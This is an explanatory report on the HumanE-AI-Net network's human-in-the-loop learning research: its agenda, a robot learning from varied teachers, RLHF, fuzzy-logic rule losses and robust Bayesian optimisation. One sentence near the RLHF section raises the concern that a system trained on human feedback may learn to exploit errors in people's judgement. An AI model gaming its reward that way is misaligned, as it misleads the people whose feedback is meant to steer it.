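# Human-in-the-loop machine learning, reasoning and planning in the HumanE-AI-Net research agenda

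## The research theme, its aims and how the work was organised

HumanE-AI-Net was a network of European universities, research centres and companies that worked from September 2020 to August 2024 on artificial intelligence meant to extend people's own abilities. The European Union funded it through Horizon 2020, under the ICT-48-2020 call for networks of AI excellence centres (grant 952026). The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) coordinated the network, and its launch announcement, *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020), gives the size of the project as 53 partners in 21 countries, with about €12 million of EU money. Airbus, SAP, Philips and Thales took part alongside the academic centres. fortiss' *HumaneAI*, the project page of a partner institute in Munich, lists five streams of research, one of which is human-in-the-loop machine learning, reasoning and planning. The other four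 cover perceiving and modelling the world through several kinds of signal, collaboration between people and AI systems, AI at the scale of whole societies, and ethics, law and responsibility. The human-in-the-loop stream dealt with systems that people can follow, correct and add knowledge to while the systems are running.

HumanE-AI-Net ended on 31 August 2024. The University of Bologna, one of the partners, and fortiss both give this date, and Bologna also lists a duration of 48 months and an EU contribution of €11,996,875. The network's entry on a European AI research platform gives the original end date, 31 August 2023, which matches DFKI's remark at the launch that the EU was funding the project "initially for three years".

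### What it means to have a person in the loop

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person takes part while the system learns, reasons or plans, whereas in much of machine learning people only prepare the data and receive the result.

An ordinary route planner in a car, for example, computes a route and displays it. A human-in-the-loop planner would show which roads it is comparing and on what grounds, and the driver could interrupt to rule out a lane that floods after rain. The planner would then change the route (planning), work out that other low-lying lanes nearby are probably under water too (reasoning), and avoid them after the next storm without a reminder (learning).

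Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argued that several systems described as human-in-the-loop are misnamed, because the person controls the system and the AI supports the person. They call such systems AI-in-the-loop. By that standard, HumanE-AI-Net's aims fit both labels. Its planners wanted users to keep final control, but much of the technical programme concerned machines that learn from people's knowledge and corrections.

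### The 2019 plan and its three gaps

The programme for this theme comes from HumanE AI, a preparatory project that preceded the network and ran through 2019. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, 35 partners from 17 countries joined that project to draft a research agenda. James Crowley of the French institute Inria and Paul Lukowicz of DFKI compiled the agenda from a series of workshops and text by fourteen contributors. In section 3.1 of *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (2019), they set out what human-in-the-loop learning, reasoning and planning would require. They wanted a system to report on its progress and take in what people know during a task, as well as explaining its results at the end. They thought three gaps in knowledge and technology kept existing methods from achieving this.

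The first gap Crowley and Lukowicz listed concerns how a system stores knowledge. A neural network stores it as large arrays of numbers, which suit learning from data but mean nothing to a reader. A symbolic rule such as "every penguin is a bird" is easy to read and to combine with other rules, but somebody has to write it down. They wanted researchers to try a wide variety of hybrid representations, which combine the two approaches. Examples include logic tensor networks, in which a neural network computes degrees of truth for logical statements, and embeddings of knowledge graphs, which turn linked facts (such as "Paris is the capital of France") into positions in a numerical space.

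The next gap was in how systems explained their outputs. Some methods of the time linked an output directly to the input, for instance by identifying the data responsible for it. People instead explain a conclusion by going through the ideas that led them to it, which works because the listener has the same ideas. Crowley and Lukowicz therefore asked for systems that can reason about internal representations shared with a person. This depends on hybrid representations, because a system and a person can share only what the person can read.

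People still lacked a way to add their understanding during learning. This understanding included conceptual categories, knowledge of cause and effect, and common sense, and the network's researchers expected it to make learning more efficient and its results more robust. The history of expert systems shows why the timing matters. In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation used R1, a program with about 500 rules, to help salespeople configure its Vax computers, and it repaid the investment tenfold within a year. Crowley, Coutaz and colleagues (2022) describe this case in *A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*. They write that expert systems still failed to spread, largely because human expertise cost so much to encode, and that much expertise is practical know-how that the formal methods of the period could not express. A person who corrects a system as it works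 would supply knowledge in smaller pieces, when it is needed.

### Five problem areas

Crowley and Lukowicz divided the programme into five problems. They began with the link between symbolic and "sub-symbolic" (numerical) learning. They drew on a remark by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and colleagues that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". Many researchers agreed that the two approaches should be combined but disagreed on how. Surveys by the project's members had found proposals based on graph theory, linear algebra, propositional logic, fuzzy logic and continuous differentiable functions.

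Pearl's forecast now looks weaker than it did in 2019, because much of the progress in AI since then has come from training ever larger statistical models. But a second argument for hybrids does not depend on the forecast. A person can read a rule, dispute it and replace it, which nobody can do with a single weight in a neural network.

Narratives were the plan's most distinctive proposal. The idea goes back to the scripts of 1970s AI, which were stereotyped sequences of events such as a visit to a restaurant. To avoid the limits of that earlier work, Crowley and Lukowicz wanted systems to generate scripts automatically. A narrative, in their sense, places events in a context and gives their origins and consequences. For example, a log might record that a cup stood on the table at noon and lay on the floor five minutes later, while a narrative would add that the cat knocked it off, which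 nobody saw, and that the next cup will fall too unless someone moves it from the edge. Crowley and Lukowicz asked how AI systems could learn from the stories people tell, how they could present their own reasoning as a story, and how a person and a system could write and revise one together. A story can persuade people without accurately describing the system's computation, and they proposed no test for telling a faithful account from a merely plausible one.

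The area they called continuous and incremental learning involves people most directly, and most of it builds on reinforcement learning. At each step, a reinforcement learning system is in some state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Over many rounds it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network for this, and people typically cannot understand how the network represents the state. Crowley and Lukowicz proposed that the system should first learn an intelligible abstraction of the world, with its states and the possible moves between them, and only then learn a reward function over that abstraction. A person could then see, for example, that a household robot does not distinguish a full cup from an empty one, and could object before it tips one over.

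The researchers wanted explanations to draw on the same shared models. Earlier work by consortium members suggested some ways to do this. One approach used very large knowledge graphs to build explanations that the data alone could not supply. Another extracted rules from a trained model, both factual (the bank refused the loan because the income was too low) and counterfactual (the bank would have agreed if the income had been higher).

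With such representations in place, a person could teach in four ways that Crowley and Lukowicz name:

- giving the reason for an error ("this is wrong because…");
- reacting, without meaning to teach, through behaviour, voice or facial expression;
- showing the system what to do, so that it can imitate;
- answering questions that the system raises ("Should we explore this?"), a technique known as active learning.

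Different kinds of feedback make very different demands on the person and the system. A frown takes no effort but is ambiguous. A reason can identify the mistaken belief, but only if that belief appears in the system's representation, which is why the plan puts representation before feedback. One of the network's later projects, on a robot that adapts to different teachers, used reward, instruction and demonstration as teaching signals.

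Composition, the fourth area, is less closely connected with the person in the loop. Crowley and Lukowicz observed that several breakthroughs had come from joining well-understood parts. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combined a deep network that judged board positions with reinforcement learning and a probabilistic search through possible moves. Engineers put such combinations together by trial and error and had no theory to predict which ones would be stable. The proposal was to translate a system's overall goal into an optimisation problem with constraints. Splitting that problem into parts would then correspond to splitting the system into components, and people could trace a decision in one component back to the outputs of others. Automated machine learning, in which software selects and configures the learning algorithms, was to build on this so that people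 without deep expertise could develop and maintain such systems. Users benefit mostly indirectly, because a system made of simpler parts is easier to inspect.

The last area is uncertainty. By 2019 researchers already had usable tools for estimating the uncertainty of a single model. They could run a neural network many times with random parts switched off and measure how much the answers varied. They could also use conformal methods, which check a model against examples kept aside and then give a range that contains the true value in, say, 90 percent of cases, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Systems with several components were harder. If the ranges from two components each fail in 10 percent of cases, the failures may occur in different cases, so both ranges are guaranteed to hold in only 80 percent. Crowley and Lukowicz wanted methods for carrying uncertainty through a composite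 system and expressing it in terms that people understand. Sound estimates matter for human-in-the-loop systems because a system can use them to decide whether to act, gather more data or ask the person for clarification.

### Microprojects

Crowley and Lukowicz also recommended organising the work into "micro-projects", in which a few researchers from several centres would work together in one place for a limited time on one specific problem. Each had to produce a tangible result, such as a publication, a dataset, a toolbox or a demonstrator. Each theme could have its own budget for micro-projects and distribute it through a light internal procedure, based on quality and contribution to the theme's agenda. They preferred this to a programme fixed years ahead because small groups could respond quickly to problems and opportunities as they appeared, "without having to wait for the multi year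 funding cycles". The format also suited the kind of gap they had in mind, between the specialities of existing centres, because two centres could work together on one question without changing the rest of their programmes.

In practice, the microprojects varied in size and length. *HumanE AI Net*, a page from ISIR, a robotics institute at Sorbonne University, describes groups of two to five partners working for one to six months. The network's official report on CORDIS gives two or more partners and a typical length of one to four months. Besides the robot with many teachers, ISIR worked with Aalto University on user interfaces that adapt to how each person searches a screen, and with Örebro University and SoftBank Robotics Europe on robots that volunteer useful information. A few months is enough to build and try out a method of this kind, but it is short for developing a general theory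 of composition or following people as they teach the same machine over a year.

In its first 18 months, the network started nearly 70 microprojects and counted 82 publications, some of them in *Nature* and *PNAS*. Both figures cover all five themes. The publication count is a rough measure of what the microprojects achieved, because the network's list on CORDIS includes an article from the August 2020 issue of the magazine *Computer*, published before the network began.

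The network did not report official results separately for the human-in-the-loop theme either. Every year it issued one set of microproject results covering learning, reasoning, perception and interaction, and its three reports on research results draw on all five themes. The theme's output is easier to see in individual projects and publications. In one microproject, described in AI4EU's *Neural symbolic integration explainability and reasoning KENN*, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento combined their earlier research on Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks, an architecture for merging knowledge into a neural network. The Trento group also lists a microproject on contextual default reasoning, which concerns conclusions that normally hold but have exceptions in particular circumstances. Members of the Amsterdam group published on differentiable fuzzy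 logic, a way of training neural networks on logical rules. Other researchers in the network published on delegation, which means choosing during a task whether the person or the machine makes the next decision.

### How the agenda changed

By the end of those 18 months, the network had revised its agenda in three respects, which it reported on CORDIS as a major result. Narratives, previously one of five problem areas, became central to its account of shared representations. The network also widened its idea of trustworthy and explainable AI to require that, beyond a system meeting its technical specification, people, individually and as a society, should feel that they understand it and be comfortable trusting it. This is a fair demand on a system that people have to work with, but measuring it is risky because someone can feel at ease with a system that is wrong.

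The other change was a new framework for collaboration between people and AI. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Intelligent Systems*, Crowley and colleagues report that it was first developed by a working group of AI4EU, a European project that built a shared platform for AI research, and that HumanE-AI-Net then adopted and expanded it. They describe five levels of collaboration, each relying on the abilities of the levels below it, and illustrate them with an imaginary household robot.

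| Level | What the partners share | Example with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Immediate signals and movements | Steering through a crowd of pedestrians |
| Situational | A picture of what is present and how it is related | Moving through a network of named places |
| Operational | Goals, plans and authority | Watching a sauce so that it does not burn |
| Praxical | Know-how and social norms | Learning where the owner keeps things |
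| Creative | Problems, ideas and criticism | Inventing a recipe when ingredients are missing |

At the reactive level, a simple calculation can warn of a collision. If a pedestrian's direction from the robot hardly changes while the distance shrinks, the two may be about to collide. The distance divided by the speed of approach gives the time left, so six metres at two metres per second leaves three seconds. Human reflexes take between 80 and 300 milliseconds, so the robot has to react on a similar timescale. At higher levels, the difficulty is reaching agreement. At the operational level, the partners must settle who may overrule whom. One of them may hold all the authority, each may hold it over certain tasks and hand some over, or both may be free to start tasks as they see fit.

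Crowley and colleagues propose that an explanation, given as a narrative, should answer six questions, each tied to something the partners need to share. "What" and "where" describe the current situation, "why" gives the situation they want to reach, "how" gives the sequence of actions, "when" gives the conditions for carrying them out, and "who" identifies the partner with the authority to act. After a failure, the same narrative can help show whether the system represented the situation incorrectly or made a wrong assumption. This proposal is more specific than the 2019 plan, which asked for narratives without specifying what they must contain.

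The framework is a way of sorting problems, and Crowley and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. They found the same three needs at every level: comprehension, explanation and learning. They also thought that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, looked well suited to communication at all levels. Section 3.1 of the 2019 plan does not mention large language models, but HumanE-AI-Net later reported separately on its work with them. In 2022 Crowley and colleagues still counted efficient learning through interaction with a teacher among the open challenges. Deep reinforcement learning can need an extremely large number of trials, which researchers usually run in a simulator.

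## A robot that learns from people who teach in different ways

Some people praise a robot when it does the right thing, some speak up only when it makes a mistake, and others want it to wait for instructions. The Sorbonne robotics institute ISIR and the Athena Research Center in Greece worked on this problem in a microproject, with Mehdi Khamassi of ISIR as the contact. AI4Europe's *Coping with the variability of human feedback during interactive learning* lists it under the code TMP-031. In ISIR's example, a person and a robot put objects into boxes, but only one of them can reach certain objects, so they have to pass things across. The robot should work out how its partner gives feedback while they sort.

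### How to read a silent teacher

An invented example shows why the teaching style matters. Suppose half of a robot's actions are right. One teacher, the praiser, praises 90 percent of right actions and 5 percent of wrong ones, and never objects. The praiser is therefore silent after 10 percent of right actions and 95 percent of wrong ones, so when the robot hears nothing, the chance that its action was right is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10 percent. Another teacher, the critic, objects to 90 percent of wrong actions and 5 percent of right ones, and never praises. When the critic is silent, the chance that the action was right is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 percent.

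A robot that assigns equal probability to both teachers learns nothing from silence, because the chance that its action was right stays at 50 percent. Once the teacher speaks, the robot can identify the teacher's style, since only the praiser praises and only the critic objects. It can then reinterpret every earlier silence.

Real teachers also change their habits. If the praiser gets tired and starts to praise only one right action in ten, silence means almost nothing, and the chance that an unpraised action was right is now 49 percent. A robot that kept using the old figures would still put that chance at 10 percent and might give up good behaviour.

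In *Coping with the variability in humans reward during simulated human-robot interactions* (2020), Dromnelle, Girard and colleagues compared the different ways people reward a robot with the ways parents teach. Some parents reward a child for every brick placed correctly in a tower, while others reward the first few and then take it for granted that the rest are right. One remedy is to score each signal against the teacher's average, so that silence from a teacher who mostly criticizes counts as mild praise. Dromnelle and colleagues noted that this fails with people who praise at first and then stop.

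*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two older methods that interpret praise differently. TAMER treats feedback as a measure of how good an action is, while COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action is than the robot's current behaviour. Under COACH's interpretation, it makes sense for praise to fade as the robot learns, because once the robot usually does the right thing, doing it again is no longer an improvement.

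Silence may also mean that the teacher does not know which action is best. In *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, He, Chen and An (2020) point out that trainers in this position may give no feedback, or may praise a poor action and object to the best one.

### The plan and what came of it

Khamassi's group planned to use an ensemble method, in which the robot would learn models of several feedback strategies and combine them to tune its reinforcement learning during the interaction. The group intended to derive the optimal solution mathematically and then use simulations to measure how close the ensemble came to it.

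The closest publication is *Reducing Computational Cost During Robot Navigation and Human–Robot Interaction* (Dromnelle, Renaudo and colleagues, 2022). Its authors, who include Khamassi and Petros Maragos of the Athena Research Center, acknowledge funding from HumanE-AI-Net but do not name the microproject. Their robot copes with unreliable teachers but does not learn a model of how each teacher gives feedback. That part of TMP-031 is documented only as a plan.

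Some evidence from outside the network suggests that the idea can work. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) compared simulated robots that were learning what their user wanted. One robot considered several possible teaching strategies, while the others each assumed a single fixed strategy. The first robot made significantly smaller errors about the user's goals in nearly every condition. It kept an advantage even when the simulated users sometimes acted at random, which none of its models allowed for.

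The technical basis of the 2022 article is Dromnelle's paper from May 2020, which predates the network and was funded by the French defence procurement agency and other sources. It approaches the problem indirectly, by making the robot depend less on the teacher.

### Learning with and without a model

The robot combines two kinds of reinforcement learning. Both estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less.

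Model-free learning adjusts these estimates directly from experience. After each action, the robot applies the rule

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state and max Q(s′,·) is the value of the best action there. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the robot expected.

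Dromnelle and colleagues set α to 0.6 and γ to 0.9. If all estimates start at zero and the robot earns a reward of 1, the value of its last action rises to 0.6. The value of the action before that stays at zero until the next success, when it rises to 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.32. The reward affects one earlier action with each success, so in a task of six actions the robot must succeed six times before its first action gains any value. Each decision still takes little computation, because the robot only looks up numbers in a table.

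Model-based learning builds a picture of how the world works and plans with it. The robot counts how often action a in state s has led to each new state s′ and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimated probability T(s,a,s′). It also stores the latest reward for each action. It then calculates

Q(s,a) ← Σ T(s,a,s′) [R(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,·)]

adding up over all the states that might follow, and repeats the calculation across its model. One reward is enough to change the value of every state from which the robot knows a route to it. This makes learning fast and planning slow. In a navigation task in the 2022 article, planning took about 1,000 times as much computing time as the table.

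### How the robot chooses between them

A component called the meta-controller decides at every step which learner will choose the action. It measures how uncertain each learner is by the entropy H of its action probabilities. Entropy is zero when a learner is sure of one action and reaches 2.8 bits when seven actions are equally likely. The meta-controller also keeps a running average of the time T that each learner takes to decide. Each learner's score is

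score = −(H + κT), with κ = e^(−9H′)

where H′ is the entropy of the model-free learner. The higher a learner's score, the more likely it is to take control.

The weight κ makes computing time matter only once the model-free learner, which needs little computation, has learned something. When this learner rates two actions as equally good, H′ is 1 bit and κ is about 0.0001, so computing time has almost no effect on which learner the robot uses. When H′ falls to 0.1, κ rises to about 0.41. The robot therefore tends to plan early on and to use the model-free learner later. Both learners update their estimates after every action, whichever one chose it, so the model-free learner also learns good actions from the planner's choices.

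### Sorting cubes with simulated people

Dromnelle and colleagues tested this in 2020 on two simulated tasks. In the simpler one, a robot arm had to put a red, a green and a blue cube into boxes of the same colours. The task had 112 states and seven actions, and the robot earned one unit of reward when all three cubes were in place. In the harder task, it had to place the red cube first, then the green and then the blue, and it had to start again after any mistake. Three lights showed how much of the sequence was complete, which brought the number of states to 147. Before either task, the robot spent 1,000 steps moving cubes without reward to build its model.

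The people were simulated too. They could congratulate the robot on a right action or take over and choose where a cube went, and they forgot to intervene about 10 percent of the time. Congratulation added 0.1 to the value of the praised action the next time the robot had to choose in the same situation, but did not change Q itself. The robot's choice rule was so sensitive to differences in value that this bonus multiplied the odds of the praised action by about 148.

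The researchers compared four robots over 50 runs each. In the simpler task, they also found how many interventions each robot needed to reach its highest rate of reward, beyond which more help made no difference:

| How the robot chose actions | Congratulations needed | Takeovers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning only | 300 | 200 |
| Model-based learning only | 50 | 50 |
| Switching at random | 20 | 50 |
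| Switching by certainty and cost | 30 | 50 |

Combining the two methods greatly reduced the need for praise, but switching between them at random worked just as well as using the meta-controller. The meta-controller's advantage was that it earned about as much reward as random switching while using little more computing time than model-free learning alone. Takeovers helped all four robots more than congratulations did, but they required more of the person.

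Every robot learned more slowly in the harder task. After 10,000 steps, the model-free robot had earned about 40 percent less reward than in the simpler task, the model-based robot about 20 percent less and the two switching robots about 30 percent less. The robots that could plan needed several hundred interventions to perform their best, compared with 50 or fewer in the simpler task. The meta-controller still gave the best performance with little computation, but the robot clearly depended more on its teacher in the harder task.

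Dromnelle and colleagues concluded that the combined system performs robustly however much human feedback varies, but they tested only some kinds of variation. Their simulated people differed in how often and how long they helped, and in whether they praised the robot or took over from it, but none objected to wrong actions. The researchers left punishment to future work, so they did not test the critic from the silence example.

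The robot also earned its unit of reward for finishing a task whether or not a teacher was watching, and could learn the simpler task alone. The experiments show that planning can make up for a lack of praise when the robot can recognise success by itself. A robot in a home often can't do this, because only the owner knows which shelf a cup belongs on. Dromnelle and colleagues listed a robot that gets all its reward from people as a case still to study.

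### Teachers who make mistakes, and a partner who changes the goal

In the 2022 article, Dromnelle and colleagues tested the simpler task further by varying how often simulated teachers forgot to help and how often they taught the wrong thing, for instance by praising the robot for putting the red cube in the green box. The model-free robot lost more reward than the robots that could plan, and the meta-controller used about a tenth of the computing time of planning alone. When teachers were nearly always wrong, however, every robot ended with less reward than if nobody had taught it.

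The researchers had planned to run this experiment with real people and a Baxter robot, but dropped this plan because of the 2020 lockdowns. The article does include a real robot, which learned to navigate an arena without a teacher.

A further simulation came closer to ISIR's example of passing objects across a table. The robot and a simulated partner each had an area that the other could not reach and shared the space between. They had to move three cubes into the robot's container. Halfway through, without warning, the goal changed to putting the cubes in the partner's container. Until then, the meta-controller had performed as well as the model-based robot with a third of the computation. After the change, its performance collapsed, and even the model-free robot caught up with it.

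The collapse came from how the meta-controller measured the quality of learning. When the old goal stopped giving rewards, the planner cleared its estimates and became uncertain. The model-free learner's values fade slowly, so its uncertainty stayed low even though those values were out of date, and the meta-controller gave control to the less uncertain of the two. Meanwhile, the simulated partner, which also planned, had begun looking for the new goal, so the robot and its partner kept undoing each other's work.

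The researchers added a detector that compares the planner's values before and after each update. When the similarity between them falls below 0.7, the robot erases its model-free habits. This restored the robot's performance. They chose the threshold by looking at 200 simulations of the same tasks, so it may need adjusting elsewhere. The partner also had only one way of working, so nobody tested whether the robot could tell a person who wants it to take the initiative from one who wants it to wait.

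### Learning from many people at once

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, has a related problem on a larger scale. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

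The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a person prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Dromnelle's robot uses a formula of the same form to turn values into actions, whereas RLHF uses it in reverse to infer values from people's choices.

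When a single reward is used for everyone, disagreement between people looks the same as indecision. Suppose 60 percent of people like short answers, 40 percent like long ones, and each person chooses the kind they like 95 percent of the time. Short answers then win 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59 percent of comparisons. Bradley-Terry gives them a lead of only 0.36 points, the same as if every person slightly preferred short answers. A language model trained to maximise this reward would learn to give short answers to everybody, including the 40 percent who dislike them.

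Developers can recover the lost information if they record who made each choice. In the divided population, two choices by the same person agree about 90 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent if everyone had the same slight preference. A system could use such patterns to learn a separate reward for each person or group, much as TMP-031's robot was to learn its teacher's style. But one person may supply only a few comparisons, which makes an individual reward hard to estimate.

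Researchers have criticised how these methods model people for some time. In a 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, David Lindner wrote that most methods assume people are unbiased and "noisily rational", meaning that they tend to choose the better option and err only at random. He called for models that account for the person, the context and changes over time. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and describes comparisons between pairs of outputs as a very limited form of feedback. Its framework treats what a person knows and how tired they are as part of the feedback situation. The three-year HUmLrn project, which Politecnico di Milano's *Research Projects* lists as starting in September 2025, aims to combine corrections, preferences and other signals.

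ISIR's teachers could all want the red cube in the red box and differ only in how they show it, so a good model of each teacher would lead the robot to the same goal. People who rate a language model's answers may want different things. Modelling the raters better can reveal that disagreement, but someone still has to decide whether to train one system for everyone or adapt it to each user.

A robot with one teacher also has to adapt within a few dozen or a few hundred interventions, while the person is waiting. RLHF usually pools judgements from many people, and Kaufmann and colleagues include in their definition that the person need not be present continuously. When people must choose between two answers, the system doesn't have to interpret a lack of feedback, but it does when they are given an optional thumbs-up button.

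Dromnelle's robot could recover from bad teaching because it also earned a reward for finishing the task. In RLHF as Kaufmann and colleagues define it, however, human feedback is the only source of information about the goal. They describe the concern that a system may learn to exploit errors in people's judgement. If it did, there would be no independent reward to correct it.

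## Adding human knowledge to learning through rules and expert judgement

People can give a learning system rules that apply to every case, such as "every cat is an animal", as well as praise for single actions. Crowley and Lukowicz wanted people to supply this more general knowledge too, and wrote that it could make learning more efficient and the results more robust. CORDIS's *Project Results*, which includes the network's official publication list, has two relevant papers. One examines how neural networks learn from logical rules, and the other examines how a search for the best option can use advice that may be wrong.

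### Turning a rule into part of the loss

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Training calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The loss usually comes from examples that people have labelled. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), by van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, studies losses that also contain rules. A rule can help even with unlabelled pictures, because it can reveal that two of the network's answers conflict.

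In classical logic a rule is either kept or broken. A small change in the weights usually leaves a broken rule broken, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. Fuzzy logic avoids this by allowing any degree of truth between 0 and 1. The network's own scores serve as the truth values of simple statements such as "this is a cat". Operators, which are functions that stand in for "and", "or", "if" and "for all", combine these scores into a truth value for the whole rule. The loss is then

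loss = error on labelled examples − w × truth of the rules

where w sets how much the rules count.

Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a picture with two objects. The network scores the first object 0.9 for being a chair and the second 0.95 for being part of it. It also scores the second object 0.5 for being a cushion and 0.1 for being an armrest. Someone has supplied the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. With one set of operators, the rule has a truth value of 0.61, and this value would rise fastest if the network raised its score for "cushion" (a gradient of 0.77, against 0.43 for "armrest"). A person who knew the rule but could not see the picture would probably make the same correction.

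### The same rule can teach different things

Suppose the rule is "if cat, then animal", and the network scores a picture a = 0.9 for "cat" and c = 0.3 for "animal". The Reichenbach implication defines the truth of the rule as

1 − a + ac = 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37

The gradient of the rule's truth is a, or 0.9, for "animal" and c − 1, or −0.7, for "cat". Training can therefore make the rule truer by raising "animal" or by lowering "cat". Moving each score by a tenth of its gradient would raise "animal" to 0.39, lower "cat" to 0.83, and raise the truth of the rule to 0.49. In classical logic, raising "animal" corresponds to modus ponens (this is a cat, so it is an animal), and lowering "cat" corresponds to modus tollens (this is not an animal, so it is not a cat).

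Other implications agree with Reichenbach's when both scores are exactly 0 or 1, but they divide the correction differently:

| Implication | Truth value when a is greater than c | For this picture | Gradient for "animal" | Gradient for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.37 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + c | 0.40 | 1 | −1 |
| Goguen | c / a | 0.33 | 1.11 | −0.37 |
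| Gödel | c | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

The Gödel implication changes only "animal". This is the right correction if the picture shows a cat, but if it shows a teapot, training will teach the network that the teapot is an animal.

Van Krieken and colleagues argue that mistakes of the teapot kind are more common. Their example is the rule that all ravens are black. Most things are neither ravens nor black, so when a network labels something a non-black raven, it has probably mistaken something else for a raven. It may also have found a real exception, such as a raven covered in red paint, and the network's scores alone are not enough to tell which.

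Exceptions also matter when choosing the "for all" operator, which combines the rule's truth values across many pictures. If it takes the minimum, only the picture with the lowest truth value affects training, and that picture may be the painted raven. The Łukasiewicz version is worse because, with ten pictures, it produces a gradient for only one in 3,628,800 possible combinations of truth values. Van Krieken and colleagues had the most success with adding up the logarithms of the truth values, which gives every picture some influence and the worst violations the most.

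### Rules about handwritten digits

They tested the operators on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, with labels for only 1 percent of the images. A network trained on the labels alone recognised 95.2 percent of the test digits. They then added rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit" and "if one image shows a zero and another shows the same digit, the other shows a zero". A second set of rules described pairs of digits that add up to nine.

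With the other operators fixed, the Reichenbach implication raised accuracy to 96.3 percent, while the Gödel implication lowered it to 90.5 percent. The researchers traced the difference to the corrections. The Gödel implication only raised the "then" part of each rule, and just 5 percent of this correction, weighted by size, went to true statements, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. With Reichenbach, only 9 percent of the correction went to the "then" part, and 73 percent of that was right. The rest lowered the "if" part, and 98 percent of that was right, but this was easy because two random images both show a zero only about once in a hundred.

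The choice of operators for "and" and "or" mattered even more. With the other operators unchanged, the Łukasiewicz versions gave 97.0 percent accuracy on the rules about pairs that add up to nine, while the product versions gave 20.3 percent.

The experiments also showed a conflict between obeying logical laws and learning well. When all the operators in a family come from the same definition of "and", statements that are equivalent in classical logic generally keep equal truth values. Only one such family, based on multiplication, performed well, with 96.5 percent with the first set of rules and 96.1 percent with the second. Mixing operators from different families worked best, reaching 98.0 percent with both sets of rules together.

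If a system mixes operators from different families, rephrasing a rule can change what the network learns from it. "If cat, then animal" means the same as "nothing is a cat without being an animal". In the multiplication family, both versions have a truth value of 0.37 for the picture above. If the system combines Reichenbach's "if" with Łukasiewicz's "and", the second version has a truth value of 0.40 and its gradients become 1 and −1.

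### Expert opinion as a cheap measurement

Much of what experts know does not fit into rules. An experienced chemist may have a good idea of which temperatures are worth trying without being able to say why. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating such opinions as measurements that are easy to obtain but may be wrong. HumanE-AI-Net helped fund the work.

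Bayesian optimisation finds the best setting when each trial is slow or expensive and there is no known formula for the result. Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield, and each experiment takes a day. The method fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far, and the model predicts the yield at every temperature with a measure of uncertainty. An acquisition function then scores the possible experiments, balancing the value of testing temperatures with high predicted yields and the value of testing those about which little is known. The chemist runs the experiment with the highest score, adds the result to the data and repeats the process. Researchers measure success by regret, the gap between the best possible result and the result of the setting finally chosen.

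A multi-fidelity version can also consult cheaper sources. If five opinions cost as much as one experiment, they may rule out much of the range. The method learns from the data how closely the opinions follow the real results, but discovering that a source is useless uses up part of the budget.

Mikkola and colleagues showed that an irrelevant secondary source can harm optimisation. In their experiment on a standard six-input test function, a real measurement used 1 unit of the budget and a query to the secondary source used 0.2. When the secondary source was a distorted version of the real function, an existing multi-fidelity method found good settings faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. When the source was an unrelated function, the same method never reached the low regret of ordinary optimisation. In a variant where each query to the useless source used 0.8 units, the method still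 used 82 percent of its budget on that source.

### Limiting the harm from bad advice

Their remedy, rMFBO, runs a cautious search alongside the multi-fidelity one. In each round, the cautious search picks the real experiment it would run next, and the multi-fidelity search proposes a query of its own, which may go to the cheap source. The method accepts this proposal only if two conditions hold:

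- the multi-fidelity model can already predict the result of the cautious experiment, with a standard deviation of at most c₁;
- the proposed query should yield enough information about the best achievable value for its cost, with a threshold of c₂.

Otherwise, it runs the cautious experiment. When it accepts the proposal, it gives the cautious search a predicted result for the skipped experiment, so that this search can continue almost as if the experiment had happened. Bad advice can therefore replace a real experiment only when the model is fairly sure of that experiment's result.

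Mikkola and colleagues proved what they call a "no harm" theorem. If the budget allows one extra real experiment, then with high probability

regret with the cheap source ≤ regret without it + ε × max(T × M × d^(T+1), 2)

Here T is the number of real experiments in the original budget, d is the number of inputs, and M reflects how strongly changes in the data affect the next choice. The user picks a tolerance ε and a confidence level q, which determine c₁ = ε / √(−2 ln(1 − q)). A tolerance of 0.1 with 90 percent confidence makes c₁ about 0.05.

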